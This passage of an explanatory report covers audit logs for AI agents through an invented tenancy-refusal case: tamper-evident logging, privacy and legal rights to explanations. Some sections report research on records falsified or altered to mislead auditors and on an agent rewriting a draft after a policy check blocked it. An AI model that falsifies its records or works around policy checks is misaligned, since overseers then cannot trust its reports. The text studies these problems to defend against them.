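Nian and colleagues use two measures of action recoverability. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the share of necessary fields recorded for each logged action, averaged across those actions. The paper gives the example of a log that notes every call to a database but leaves out the query and the data returned, so its coverage is perfect but its fidelity is almost zero.

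Context can matter just as much. In another of the paper's examples, an agent sends an email after querying customer records. The log leaves out that a policy check blocked the agent's first draft, that the agent rewrote it, and that a person approved the second version. An auditor with this log can't tell whether the email was normal or an attempt to get around the policy. A missing approval may also mean either that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval, so the log should state when no human reviewed a decision.

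Policy checkability is the most useful of the five for appeals. Nian and colleagues consider only rules that a machine can check, such as "tool X requires prior user approval". They allow three results when an auditor checks a rule against a log: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the matter is undecidable (written ⊥) because the log does not settle it.

Their main formal claim gives a condition under which this third result occurs. For a policy π, let F be the set of fields needed to check it, and let S be the steps in the agent's run that could supply those fields. If some field in F is missing from the record of every step in S, then π is undecidable. Deciding π requires every field in F, and an auditor has at most the combined records of the steps in S, so a field missing from all of them leaves the auditor unable to decide. Logging more events doesn't help unless one of them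 contains the missing field.

The paper itself describes this as "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from the definition of decidable. It is also slightly too strict for rules with several conditions. Suppose a rule requires both an approved credit agency and a matching date of birth. If the log shows that the agent used an unapproved agency, the agent broke the rule, whatever the date of birth. A missing field therefore always prevents an auditor from proving compliance with such a rule, but only sometimes prevents proof of a violation. An auditor can avoid the problem by splitting the rule in two.

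The paper defines an agent's run as auditable if seven measures, including coverage and fidelity, reach thresholds chosen for the deployment. It gives no guidance on where to set these thresholds, which makes the definition harder to apply. The tenancy case also shows that a record can meet a high threshold and still lack the field that matters.

### The refused tenancy as a log

Suppose the letting agency's policy has two relevant rules. Rule A tells the agent to refuse anybody who scores below 650 and has an unpaid debt of more than £500. Rule B allows the agent to count a debt only if the debtor's name and date of birth both match the applicant's. The log of the invented case might then look like this:

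| Entry | Time | Event | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | Instruction | "Assess application 4471", from the letting agency's account |
| 2 | 10:02:12 | Versions | Agent 3.2, with the exact model release; letting policy 7 |
| 3 | 10:02:15 | Data retrieved | Application form (tenant born 9 March 1994); six months of bank statements |
| 4 | 10:02:31 | Score received | 590, with the credit agency's reference number |
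| 5 | 10:02:40 | Identity match | Unpaid debt of £2,300, register reference 88-213. Debtor: same name as the tenant, born 2 May 1971. Result: same person |
| 6 | 10:02:44 | Refusal | Rule A; no human review |
| 7 | 10:02:45 | Message sent | Full text of the email to the tenant |

With this log, a reviewer can resolve the appeal in a few minutes. Entry 5 gives the debtor's year of birth as 1971, but entry 3 gives the tenant's as 1994, so the agent broke rule B. Without the debt, rule A no longer applies, and the refusal has no basis.

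If we delete the sentence in entry 5 that describes the debtor, the entry still includes the amount, the register reference and the result, and the other entries remain intact.

| Question | Full log | Debtor's details deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent follow rule A? | Yes, if the debt was the tenant's | Yes, if the debt was the tenant's |
| Did the agent follow rule B? | No | Undecidable |
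| Whose debt was it? | Someone with the same name, born in 1971 | Unknown |
| Where did the error arise? | In the agent's matching step | In the agent or the register, if there was an error at all |
| Did the agent make the same error with other applicants? | The agency can compare dates of birth in past matches | The agency can't check |

The shorter log makes the agency look better because it omits the only visible violation. The tenant can deny owing the money, but nothing in the log supports the denial.

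The reviewer might still discover the error by looking up reference 88-213 in the register, but the lookup would only show the register's current contents. If the entry was removed after the debtor paid, or somebody has corrected a wrong date of birth, the reviewer won't learn what the agent saw. Deleting the field from the agent's record would do no harm if another entry in that record contained the register's full response, since the proposition only applies when the field is missing from every relevant step.

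The loss barely changes two of the paper's measures, coverage and fidelity. If entries 3 to 7 are the relevant actions and an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct each, coverage remains at 100% because every action still appears. Four actions keep all five fields and one keeps four, so fidelity is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 1) / 5, or 96%, which would pass a fairly demanding threshold of 95%. A third measure, the share of decidable policies, falls from two out of two to one out of two, which is a much clearer warning. However, it falls only because the agency wrote rule B down. If the agency's policy had contained only rule A, the share would still be 100%.

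An agency should design its log from the rules it might have to prove it followed, including obvious unwritten ones such as "the debt must be the applicant's own". It can then list the fields needed to check each rule. Logging every tool call does not ensure that the calls contain those fields, though it seems more thorough.

### Other lists of fields

Sharif's format has twelve mandatory fields. Nine identify the record, the session, the agent and its version, and give the time, the action's type, details and outcome, and how thoroughly the agent's identity had been verified. Two link each record to the previous one, partly through a hash, a short fingerprint of the earlier record's contents. The last gives the phase, meaning whether the system wrote the record before, during or after the action.

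The phase field is a good addition. For high-risk systems, the format requires one record before the agent takes any action that changes the outside world, such as sending a message, and another afterwards. In the tenancy case, the first record would show that the agent had authority to send the refusal at the time, which a log written afterwards can't prove.

In other respects the format would serve the tenant poorly. It doesn't require the trail to identify the language model or the policy that governed a decision. More seriously, it forbids raw inputs and outputs in the trail and stores their hashes instead. Entry 5 would then contain a string of characters from which nobody could read the debtor's date of birth. If the agency still had the original data, it could use the hash to show that nobody had changed the data. Developers who need the original data must keep it in a separate system,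 linked to the trail by the record's number. The appeal would depend on that system, and the format sets no retention period for it.

International guidance from July 2026 for agent developers takes almost the opposite approach. It recommends logging inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the model's reasoning, including rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. It also recommends an interface through which users can inspect what an agent did for them. That interface wouldn't necessarily help the tenant, who isn't a user of the letting agency's agent. But a log that followed this guidance would probably contain the debtor's details, along with a lot of other personal data. Nian and colleagues' framework treats privacy as a constraint on the design of records but offers no specific method for balancing privacy against record-keeping, so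 it leaves open how much of that data to keep.

Sharif's document is a draft, not an official standard, although it appears on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit a draft there, and the IETF's page for the March version lists this one as an individual draft with Sharif as the only author and no IETF group behind it. The August version expires on 19 February 2027 unless somebody renews or replaces it. That version gives the old date of August 2026 for the AI Act's logging duties and wrongly describes ISO/IEC 24970, the forthcoming standard on logging, as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems. A letting agency could still borrow ideas from the draft, but a supplier's claim to conform to it does not show that the product complies with the AI Act.

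### When several agents and companies are involved

The seven entries are for a case in which one system did everything. Suppose instead that the software company's agent passed the matching to another firm's agent, which searched the register. The letting agency's log might then contain a single line for the whole step, with the result "same person".

Nian and colleagues describe responsibility as a chain that runs from the component that acted back to whoever started the task. For the match, the three links are the matching agent, the screening agent and the letting agency. They count an action as fully attributed only if the record preserves the whole chain. If the second firm's log shows a search of the register but not who requested it, an auditor can identify only the matching agent. The auditor can't tell whether the screening agent asked for a definite match or only for possible ones,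 which largely determines which firm was at fault.

Sharif's format handles part of this. When one agent delegates to another, the first must record the second's identity, a hash of the task description and, for high-risk systems, the decision to delegate before the work begins. If the agents work in parallel, each gets its own log, and the first agent's log must refer to the second's. But a hash of the task description doesn't show what the screening agent asked for, and a reference to another firm's log is useful only if that firm has kept it and will share it.

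The AI Act doesn't fully solve this problem. The provider and the deployer have separate duties to keep logs, each covering only what that company controls. The matching firm may be neither if it only supplies a component. The July 2026 guidance makes whoever operates the layer that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping the trails coherent. Here, that is probably the software company. This seems sensible, because the software company chose the matching firm and can require it by contract to keep and hand over its records. Nian and colleagues list auditing several partial records together as an open research problem.

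When one agent serves several users and stores their information together, it can also apply one user's information to another without any attack, according to research by Yang and others that Nian and colleagues cite. The tenant's supposed debt could have arisen this way, from an application the agent processed an hour earlier. Entry 5 would reveal this only if it recorded where the debt came from. If it listed the agent's own memory as the source, a reviewer could find the right explanation immediately.

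Part of a missing chain can sometimes be recovered afterwards. One method hides a statistical signal in the text that each agent writes, so someone with the key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, its accuracy in identifying agents was only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. In the tenancy case, this method might reveal which agent wrote "same person", but it could not restore the debtor's date of birth if no surviving record or text contained it.

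### How common are adequate records?

Nian and colleagues argue that most agent systems today could not pass an audit of this kind. Their main evidence is a code scan of six well-known open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. Their tool, Agent Audit, reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the language model without checking it.

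These findings concern security, and the paper acknowledges that they don't measure auditability directly. It argues that security is a prerequisite for auditability. If a tool accepts unchecked input, an attacker may be able to make an agent act in ways that its records don't accurately reflect, and if agents don't authenticate each other, nobody can be sure which one acted. This is plausible, but the connection is loose, because a system with many vulnerabilities could still log every field in the tenancy table and a very secure one could log nothing.

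The number is also uncertain. The tool placed only 134 of the 617 findings in its highest confidence tier. A later version of the tool produced 680 raw findings when run on OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant, and classified 615 of them (90.4%) as likely false positives. One can't simply apply that rate to the six projects, because most of the false positives came from OpenClaw's deliberate policy of trusting its plugins, but it does suggest that the tool's raw counts need a lot of checking.

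The choice of projects limits the evidence further. Several of the six are research projects, and none is a commercial product for screening tenants, borrowers or job applicants. Companies that sell such products may keep worse records than public code suggests, or much better ones. The researchers also built the scanning tool, and they have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

Yu's study of ZeroClaw is smaller but more relevant, because Yu looked for an audit trail in the framework and found none. A better test would be to sample real refusals by deployed agents, ask an outsider to reconstruct each one from the log alone, and count how often the outsider could tell whether the agent had used the right person's data.

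## How a record is protected, and who may see it

The letting agency keeps the log that could prove it wrong, so after a complaint an employee could change the debtor's year of birth from 1971 to 1994 and make the refusal look correct. A reviewer would probably not notice. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one careful alteration to each of 115 records left by coding agents, then showed readers altered and untouched records and asked whether anyone had tampered with them. Panels of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones. The AI reader that was best at telling them apart flagged 49% and 5% respectively. Detecting changes therefore needs a mechanical check.

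### Making changes detectable

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which lets users add entries but not change or delete old ones. This prevents accidental changes and stops ordinary employees from tampering with the log. It offers less protection against whoever administers the storage, and nothing in a copy taken outside the system shows whether someone has edited it.

A hash chain ties the entries together. It relies on a hash function H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. Each fingerprint covers the new entry, e_i, and the previous fingerprint:

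h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

The sign ‖ means that the two are joined end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. The table shows three entries from the invented tenancy log after an employee changed the year in the first one. The fingerprints are also invented and have four characters each, whereas real ones from SHA-256, a common hash function, have 64.

| Entry | Contents | Original fingerprint | Recomputed after the change |
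|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debtor born ~~1971~~ 1994; result "same person" | 7c1e | b904 |
| 2 | Refusal under rule A | 52ad | e3f7 |
| 3 | Email sent | 9f60 | 18c2 |

An auditor who recomputes the first fingerprint gets b904, finds 7c1e in the log and knows that the entry has changed. If the employee also replaces 7c1e with b904, the mismatch moves to entry 2, whose fingerprint depends on the one before. To escape detection, the employee has to recompute every fingerprint to the end of the log, which takes a computer very little time. The rebuilt chain is then consistent, and only someone who kept a copy of 9f60 can tell that it isn't the original.

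Digital signatures make a chain of entries harder to rebuild. The signer uses a private key to produce a code for each entry, and anybody with the matching public key can check it. An intruder without the private key can't sign a rebuilt chain, but the letting agency can if it holds the key. Nian and colleagues put signed records at the top of their four-level scale of integrity, which seems too high when the signer is the party under suspicion.

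Some designers therefore take the signing key away from the agent. Under the IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a draft and not a standard, the platform that operates the log signs the entries. Sharif recommends a separate recording component for agents with stronger identity checks, and argues that this component has "no incentive to omit or alter records". But if the letting agency runs the component, the agency does have that incentive.

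A Merkle tree lets a tenant verify one refusal without seeing other applicants' data. A hash chain doesn't allow this, because checking it requires all the entries. To build the tree, the agency hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single fingerprint, called the root, covers the whole log. With four entries, the agency can prove that entry 3 belongs to the log by supplying the fingerprint of entry 4 and the combined fingerprint of entries 1 and 2. The tenant hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of those in turn, and checks that the answer equals the root. Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 entries needs only 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

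Crosby and Wallach applied such trees to tamper-evident logs in 2009. Their "history tree" also gives a short proof that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it. Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers developed a few years later, put similar proofs into wide use. It records the certificates that authenticate websites in public logs that anyone can monitor.

With all these methods, the owner can still rebuild the log until someone else has seen a fingerprint. The remedy is to give fingerprints to an outsider early. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) group events into batches, compute a Merkle root for each batch and chain it to the previous one. They publish the 32-byte result on a public blockchain, while the events stay with the company.

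They then tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. With only a hash chain, their checker caught edits and deletions at nine of the ten. It missed those to the final event because no later entry depended on it. With Merkle trees, it caught those too. Only publication exposed a fork, in which an operator shows different histories to different people. These results mostly confirm how the methods work in principle and provide little evidence about determined attackers. For example, an operator who cuts off the end of the log may still escape detection unless somebody holds an outside copy.

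Publishing 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself, at the prices the paper assumes. Smaller batches cost more but leave recent events exposed for less time. At one event per second, the rate in the paper's example, a batch fills in 100 seconds. A letting agency with 2,000 applications a year and seven log entries for each would take two or three days to fill one, so it should close batches on a timer rather than wait for 100 events.

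The agency may not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend one mainly for parties who have not agreed in advance on a neutral third party, and say that a timestamping service may be cheaper for those who have. More simply, the agency could print the latest fingerprint at the bottom of the refusal email. The tenant would then have a fingerprint covering every entry up to the refusal, and the agency could not rewrite those entries without contradicting its own email.

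### What protection costs

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a system that intercepts each tool call before it runs, scans it for signs of an attack and checks it against a policy. The system then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and adds a signed, hash-chained record. In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls through a local installation, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per call. The slowest 5% took more than 14.7 milliseconds and the slowest 1% more than 23.1. Users would hardly notice these delays, since a language model typically takes at least a second to respond.

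Nian and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with the Aegis paper, cite this figure as evidence that tamper-evident records add little overhead. The Aegis team lists the timed steps as extracting the call, sending it over the network, classifying it and checking the policy. The list omits signing and hashing, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Aegis also blocked all 48 malicious tool calls in its test suite and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless ones, but the team did not test whether the log reveals tampering.

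*Agent Flight Recorder* better isolates the overhead of protecting a record. Plain logging took a median of 20.3 microseconds per event and fully protected logging took 47.6, so protection added about 27 microseconds. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the total, 48, as the addition.) Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. Most test events were synthetic, but a replay of 38 events from real coding agents showed a similarly small increase of about 14 microseconds.

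Ensuring that a record survives a crash takes more time than computing fingerprints. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a system that lets an agent act only after a database has saved the decision to disk. On one laptop, it sustained a median of 58.5 decisions per second for a single customer organisation while answering 99% of requests within half a second. That could be too slow for a large payment company, but a letting agency will rarely need even one decision per second.

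### What a valid log leaves unproved

A log that passes every check can still be wrong. The checks do not prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the system logged every event. Without an outside fingerprint, they also do not prove that the owner hasn't rebuilt the whole chain.

Dai and colleagues showed that a hash chain can verify false records. They added a hash chain to a coding tool and made the tool falsify its own records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the language model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified all 28 records. In the same way, if the letting agency's software had written 1994 as the debtor's year of birth from the start, the chain would have protected the false date.

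A record can be missing events even when no one has tried to hide them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding tool, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, records from 19 of 28 unmodified runs lacked tool calls that the model had made.

Entries can also be lost when a system answers the agent before saving the record. When Shaw set up the database this way and crashed it in five runs, it lost the records of seven decisions that the client had already received. Every chain still passed verification, because a chain missing its last entries is just a shorter valid chain. When the database saved the record first, it lost no records of returned decisions in 70 runs and 155,946 requests, despite crashes, network failures and full disks. However, 4,548 decisions reached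 the client too late to use and 287 never arrived, so an entry that approves an action doesn't prove that the action took place.

Dai and colleagues' solution is a second record that the agent's software can't write to. A separate process logs every message between the software and the language model, every program started and every file changed. A checker then compares the two records in both directions. In the cleanest test, for which the team fixed the rules beforehand, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 untouched records as containing invented or altered text. In an earlier test, the rules fixed in advance wrongly flagged 37 of 115 untouched records. The team reduced that to one by adding exemptions, some of which it wrote after reading the records.

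The experiment covered five coding tools and tasks of at most seven minutes, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for tenant screening. The principle still applies, and the credit agency can serve as the second writer, since it presumably keeps its own copy of what it sent. If that copy gives the debtor's year of birth as 1971 and the letting agency's log gives 1994, a reviewer knows which entry to investigate. The AI laboratory may also hold a record to compare with the log. In Dai and colleagues' test, one model provider's stored copies of 708 calls matched the outside record exactly.

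Few developers have built agents whose records an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote them. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps such a record.

### When the log is missing

If the logs are gone, an investigator may have only the text the agents produced. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces implicit execution tracing, a method that hides a signal in the text that can identify which agent wrote a passage. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its model's word choices. An auditor who holds the keys slides a window along the text, scores each stretch against every key and marks a boundary where the best-matching key changes.

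In the tests where tracing credited more than 80% of the text to the right agent, two AI models that used only the wording stayed below 33%, and existing watermarking methods adapted to the task reached 74% to 84%. Identifying the agent that caused a failure was much harder. An AI investigator using tracing did so in fewer than a quarter of cases when the agents' names were removed from the transcripts. Missing names were only part of the difficulty, because the investigator was right in only 33% to 54% of cases even with the names left in.

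Implicit execution tracing also requires every agent's operator to install it in advance and a trusted auditor to hold the keys. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the team did not test deliberate removal or forgery. *TRACE* (2026) points out that a watermark in text is largely lost once an agent's decision becomes a tool call. If the matching agent returned "same person" as a value in a database field, the text would probably be too short to trace.

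A surviving record of the model's development might help a little. Ojewale and colleagues (2026) designed a hash-chained, append-only trail of a language model's training, fine-tuning, deployment and monitoring. As Nian and colleagues note in *Auditable Agents*, it covers the model's life cycle and not the agent's run, so it would record that a new version went live but not that the agent matched a debt to a tenant. If wrong matches began the day after an update, the trail would help explain why, but the tenant would still need the agent's own log to show that their case was one of them.

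### Personal data in the log

A full log of the refused application contains six months of the tenant's spending and the date of birth of a stranger who owes £2,300. The GDPR allows audit trails, but it requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, keep it no longer than necessary and, in some circumstances, erase it on request. The right to erasure has exceptions for legal duties and legal claims, so the agency can probably keep what it needs while the tenant can still sue. But it needs a justification for each kind of data. The details of the debt match take up one line and could decide the appeal. Keeping individual card payments for years is harder to justify, although nobody can check the agent's calculation of the tenant's income without them.

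Erasure also conflicts with the hash chain, since deleting an entry breaks the chain just as tampering does. One compromise is to put only fingerprints in the chain and keep the content elsewhere, where the agency can delete it. Sharif's format works this way. Someone can still recover short, predictable data from its fingerprint, although the draft claims that nobody can. A century contains only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so a computer can hash them all almost instantly and find the match. Adding a long random value to the date before hashing it prevents this, if the agency keeps the value secret and deletes it with the date.

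For entries that do contain personal data, Sharif proposes "tombstones". The agency destroys the entry's content and leaves a marker with the reason for the deletion and the original fingerprint, so that a checker can accept the break. The marker shows that something was deleted, but an agency could still replace the debt match entry with a tombstone, cite data protection as the reason and destroy the evidence of its own mistake. Someone independent should approve such deletions while an appeal is possible.

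Another approach is to encrypt the content and delete the key when the data must be erased. The chain stays intact because it covers only fingerprints. *Agent Flight Recorder* gives each event its own key, but computes that key from a batch key, which is computed from a master secret. As the paper acknowledges, deleting an event's key is ineffective while the batch key exists, since the event's key can be recomputed. Under the paper's formula, anyone with the master secret can also recompute the batch key. A company that wants to be able to erase one tenant's data should therefore give each tenant an independent random key. It must also find and delete every backup of that key.

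Separate keys also allow tiered access. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive the keys to those three and read nothing else. But the company usually chooses which events are relevant, and an auditor who sees only the tenant's entries can't tell whether the agent made the same mistake with forty other applicants. A court or regulator that obtains the batch key can read the whole batch, including entries about people who have nothing to do with the dispute.

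### The OpenAI preservation order

A court can also forbid deletion. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if users had requested deletion or privacy law required it. Until then, OpenAI had normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. It objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The court also refused to let a ChatGPT user intervene in the case to protect his conversations.

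OpenAI's general duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. It still had to keep the logs it had already saved for the case and continue preserving conversations from certain accounts the publishers had identified. The court later ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

None of the technical compromises would have helped these users much, because a court that can forbid a company to delete data can also forbid it to delete the keys. The order did not affect business customers whose contracts required OpenAI to store nothing. That is a strong argument for collecting less, but it has limits when agents make decisions about people. If the letting agency's supplier stored nothing, a court could not expose the tenant's bank statements, but a reviewer would also have no record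 in which to find the wrong debt.

### Who can demand the log

Regulators have the broadest powers. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can obtain any personal data and information it needs for its work, from the software company as well as the letting agency. From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to give the competent authorities access to automatic logs on a reasoned request, but only to logs the provider controls.

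Courts can order the parties to a case to hand over relevant records. In the United States, a company must stop routine deletion once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so a serious complaint should suspend the agency's deletion schedule. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive will let courts presume that a product was defective if its maker fails to disclose evidence as ordered. The directive applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 and covers only harm such as injury, property damage or lost data, not a refused tenancy.

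Outside auditors have no general right to see an agent's log and usually get whatever access their contract provides. Under the AI Act, providers of most Annex III systems may assess their own compliance.

The GDPR gives the tenant a right to their personal data, normally within a month of asking, but not to the log as such. In Case C‑487/21 (2023), which also concerned a credit information company, the CJEU held that a person must receive a faithful and intelligible reproduction of their data, including extracts from documents or databases where they need these to exercise their rights. An agency that sent the tenant only a low score and the word "declined" would be unlikely to meet that standard. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the tenant see the credit agency's file on them, but they may be able to get the letting agency's own log only through a lawsuit.

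The company can object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or infringe other people's rights. The second objection matters here because the debtor's date of birth, which proves the mistake, is somebody else's personal data. If the agency blacks out the date, the tenant can't show that the debt belongs to another person. It could instead tell the tenant that the date of birth on the debt differs from theirs, which reveals almost nothing about the debtor.

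## Reasons for a decision, and whether an agent can give its own

A tenant who obtains every log entry about their application may still not know why the agency refused them. The entries show what the agent read and did, but not which steps affected the decision. A statement of reasons should explain why the agency reached its decision in enough detail for the tenant to challenge it.

A "reason" for the refusal can mean its cause or a justification for it. The cause is whatever led the agent to refuse, which in the hypothetical case was the match between the tenant and another person's debt. A justification is a rule that would support the refusal, whether or not the agent relied on it. Here it is rule A, under which the agency refuses anybody with a score below 650 and an unpaid debt of more than £500. An email citing rule A would be accurate but of little use to the tenant, who needs to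 know which debt the agency means and why it thinks the debt is theirs.

The justification given for a decision can also differ from its cause. Suppose the agent refused a tenant's application because of payments to a gambling site, which the agency's policy doesn't mention, but cited a debt under rule A because the policy contains that rule. If the tenant proves that the debt belongs to someone else, the agent may refuse the application again on some other ground.

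### What EU law requires

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR require companies to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision, along with its significance and likely consequences. Article 13 applies when a company collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, such as from a credit agency. Under these two articles, companies usually have to provide the information before any decision is made, so it can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 applies when the person asks, so a tenant can use it to get an explanation of a refusal that has already happened.

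The leading case on what that explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Case C‑203/22. A mobile phone company refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet relied on trade secrecy and said little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal.

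An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges within which different data were treated the same. To let her check this information, Dun & Bradstreet would also have had to list the scores that the same formula produced in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU held that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough, and that the system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. It also held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the score it sent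 her differed from the one used in the decision.

The word "actually" matters most for agents, because it seems to require the cause of the decision and not just a justification. If the agent refused the tenant because of the gambling payments, a letter that cited only rule A would not describe the principles the agent applied. A company can work out the principles behind a fixed scoring formula once and reuse them, but it may have to reconstruct an agent's principles for each run.

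A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or somebody else's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access where trade secrets were at stake. This safeguard is slow. CK won a final decision in Austria in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the Court gave its judgment in February 2025.

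The AI Act adds a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The refused tenant may not have this right, because Annex III may not cover tenant screening.

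A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because the GDPR already provides a similar right. This is fair for solely automated decisions. But Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", so it should also help people affected by decisions that a human genuinely made with an AI system's advice, to whom the GDPR doesn't clearly promise an explanation. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer organisation BEUC, says that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively, but the article's reference to "main elements" could be read to allow an explanation that falls short of this.

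It is also uncertain when the Article 86 right begins. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement to 2 December 2027 covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk, so a deployer could argue that until that rule applies, no system is high-risk and Article 86 covers nothing.

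### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

For decades, Regulation B has required American lenders that refuse an application to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. A lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

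A lender can therefore comply without telling the applicant which facts it relied on. One of the sample reasons in Regulation B is "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others". A lender that made the letting agency's mistake could give this reason and correctly state what it had considered, but the applicant would not learn which debt it meant.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible, issued two circulars on how the regulation applies to algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), concerned the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample forms. Lenders could not rely on the checklist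 if none of its reasons accurately described why they had refused, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023). The bureau's page for the second circular is now labelled "archived", which doesn't establish that the bureau withdrew it.

Lenders must still give specific reasons without the circular, because that duty comes from Regulation B itself, which has no exception for complicated models. They no longer have a clear official warning about algorithms, but they would still struggle to argue that "the model decided" is a specific reason.

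Regulation B does not cover a refused tenancy. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the landlord to name the credit agency, give the score, and tell the tenant how to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. If the debt was recorded in a separate register, the credit report may not mention it.

### Colorado's explanation

Colorado's SB 26-189 requires a deployer to send an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome. The deployer must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, and tell the person how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used. SB 26-189 does not expressly require the deployer to give reasons, and it leaves the details to the attorney general.

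The first draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), went much further. It would require the deployer to state the principal reasons specifically and accurately. A reference to internal policies would be too vague, but "credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough. If an inference contributed to the outcome, the deployer would have to identify it and the data it was based on. A deployer that couldn't explain the principal reasons accurately would break the law. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions* (2026) concludes that employers could not use a tool whose vendor can't give the reasons for an individual output.

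The duty to disclose inferences would help the refused tenant, because "this debt belongs to this tenant" is an inference. But the August draft also contained an exception for deployers that have to send a notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. They would comply by adding the information about the system and the person's rights to that notice, and would not have to add the principal reasons. A Denver letting agency that used a credit report could therefore leave out the debt match.

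The rules have since changed. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the department filed the first draft on 11 August 2026, published an interim draft on 6 October and took comments until 26 October. The rules were still not final at the hearing that day, about two months before they are due.

Business groups want the rules narrowed. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that deployers would have to name each source of personal data, including sources further up the supply chain. The Chamber would prefer to name categories such as "public records". Tracing every source may well be hard for a large company with many suppliers, but a tenant who is told only "public records" does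 not know which register to check. Crenshaw also objects to disclosing scores, because people could use them to work out how a model operates. That objection is stronger than the one to naming a register.

Privacy and consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules. Kerry Thornhill argues, in a comment published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, that a right to human review is useful to people only once they can identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it.

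Colorado also protects trade secrets more than the EU does. A deployer may withhold them if it tells the person it has done so, and the provision does not require the deployer to show them to a court or regulator first.

### Can an agent's reasoning trace serve as its reasons?

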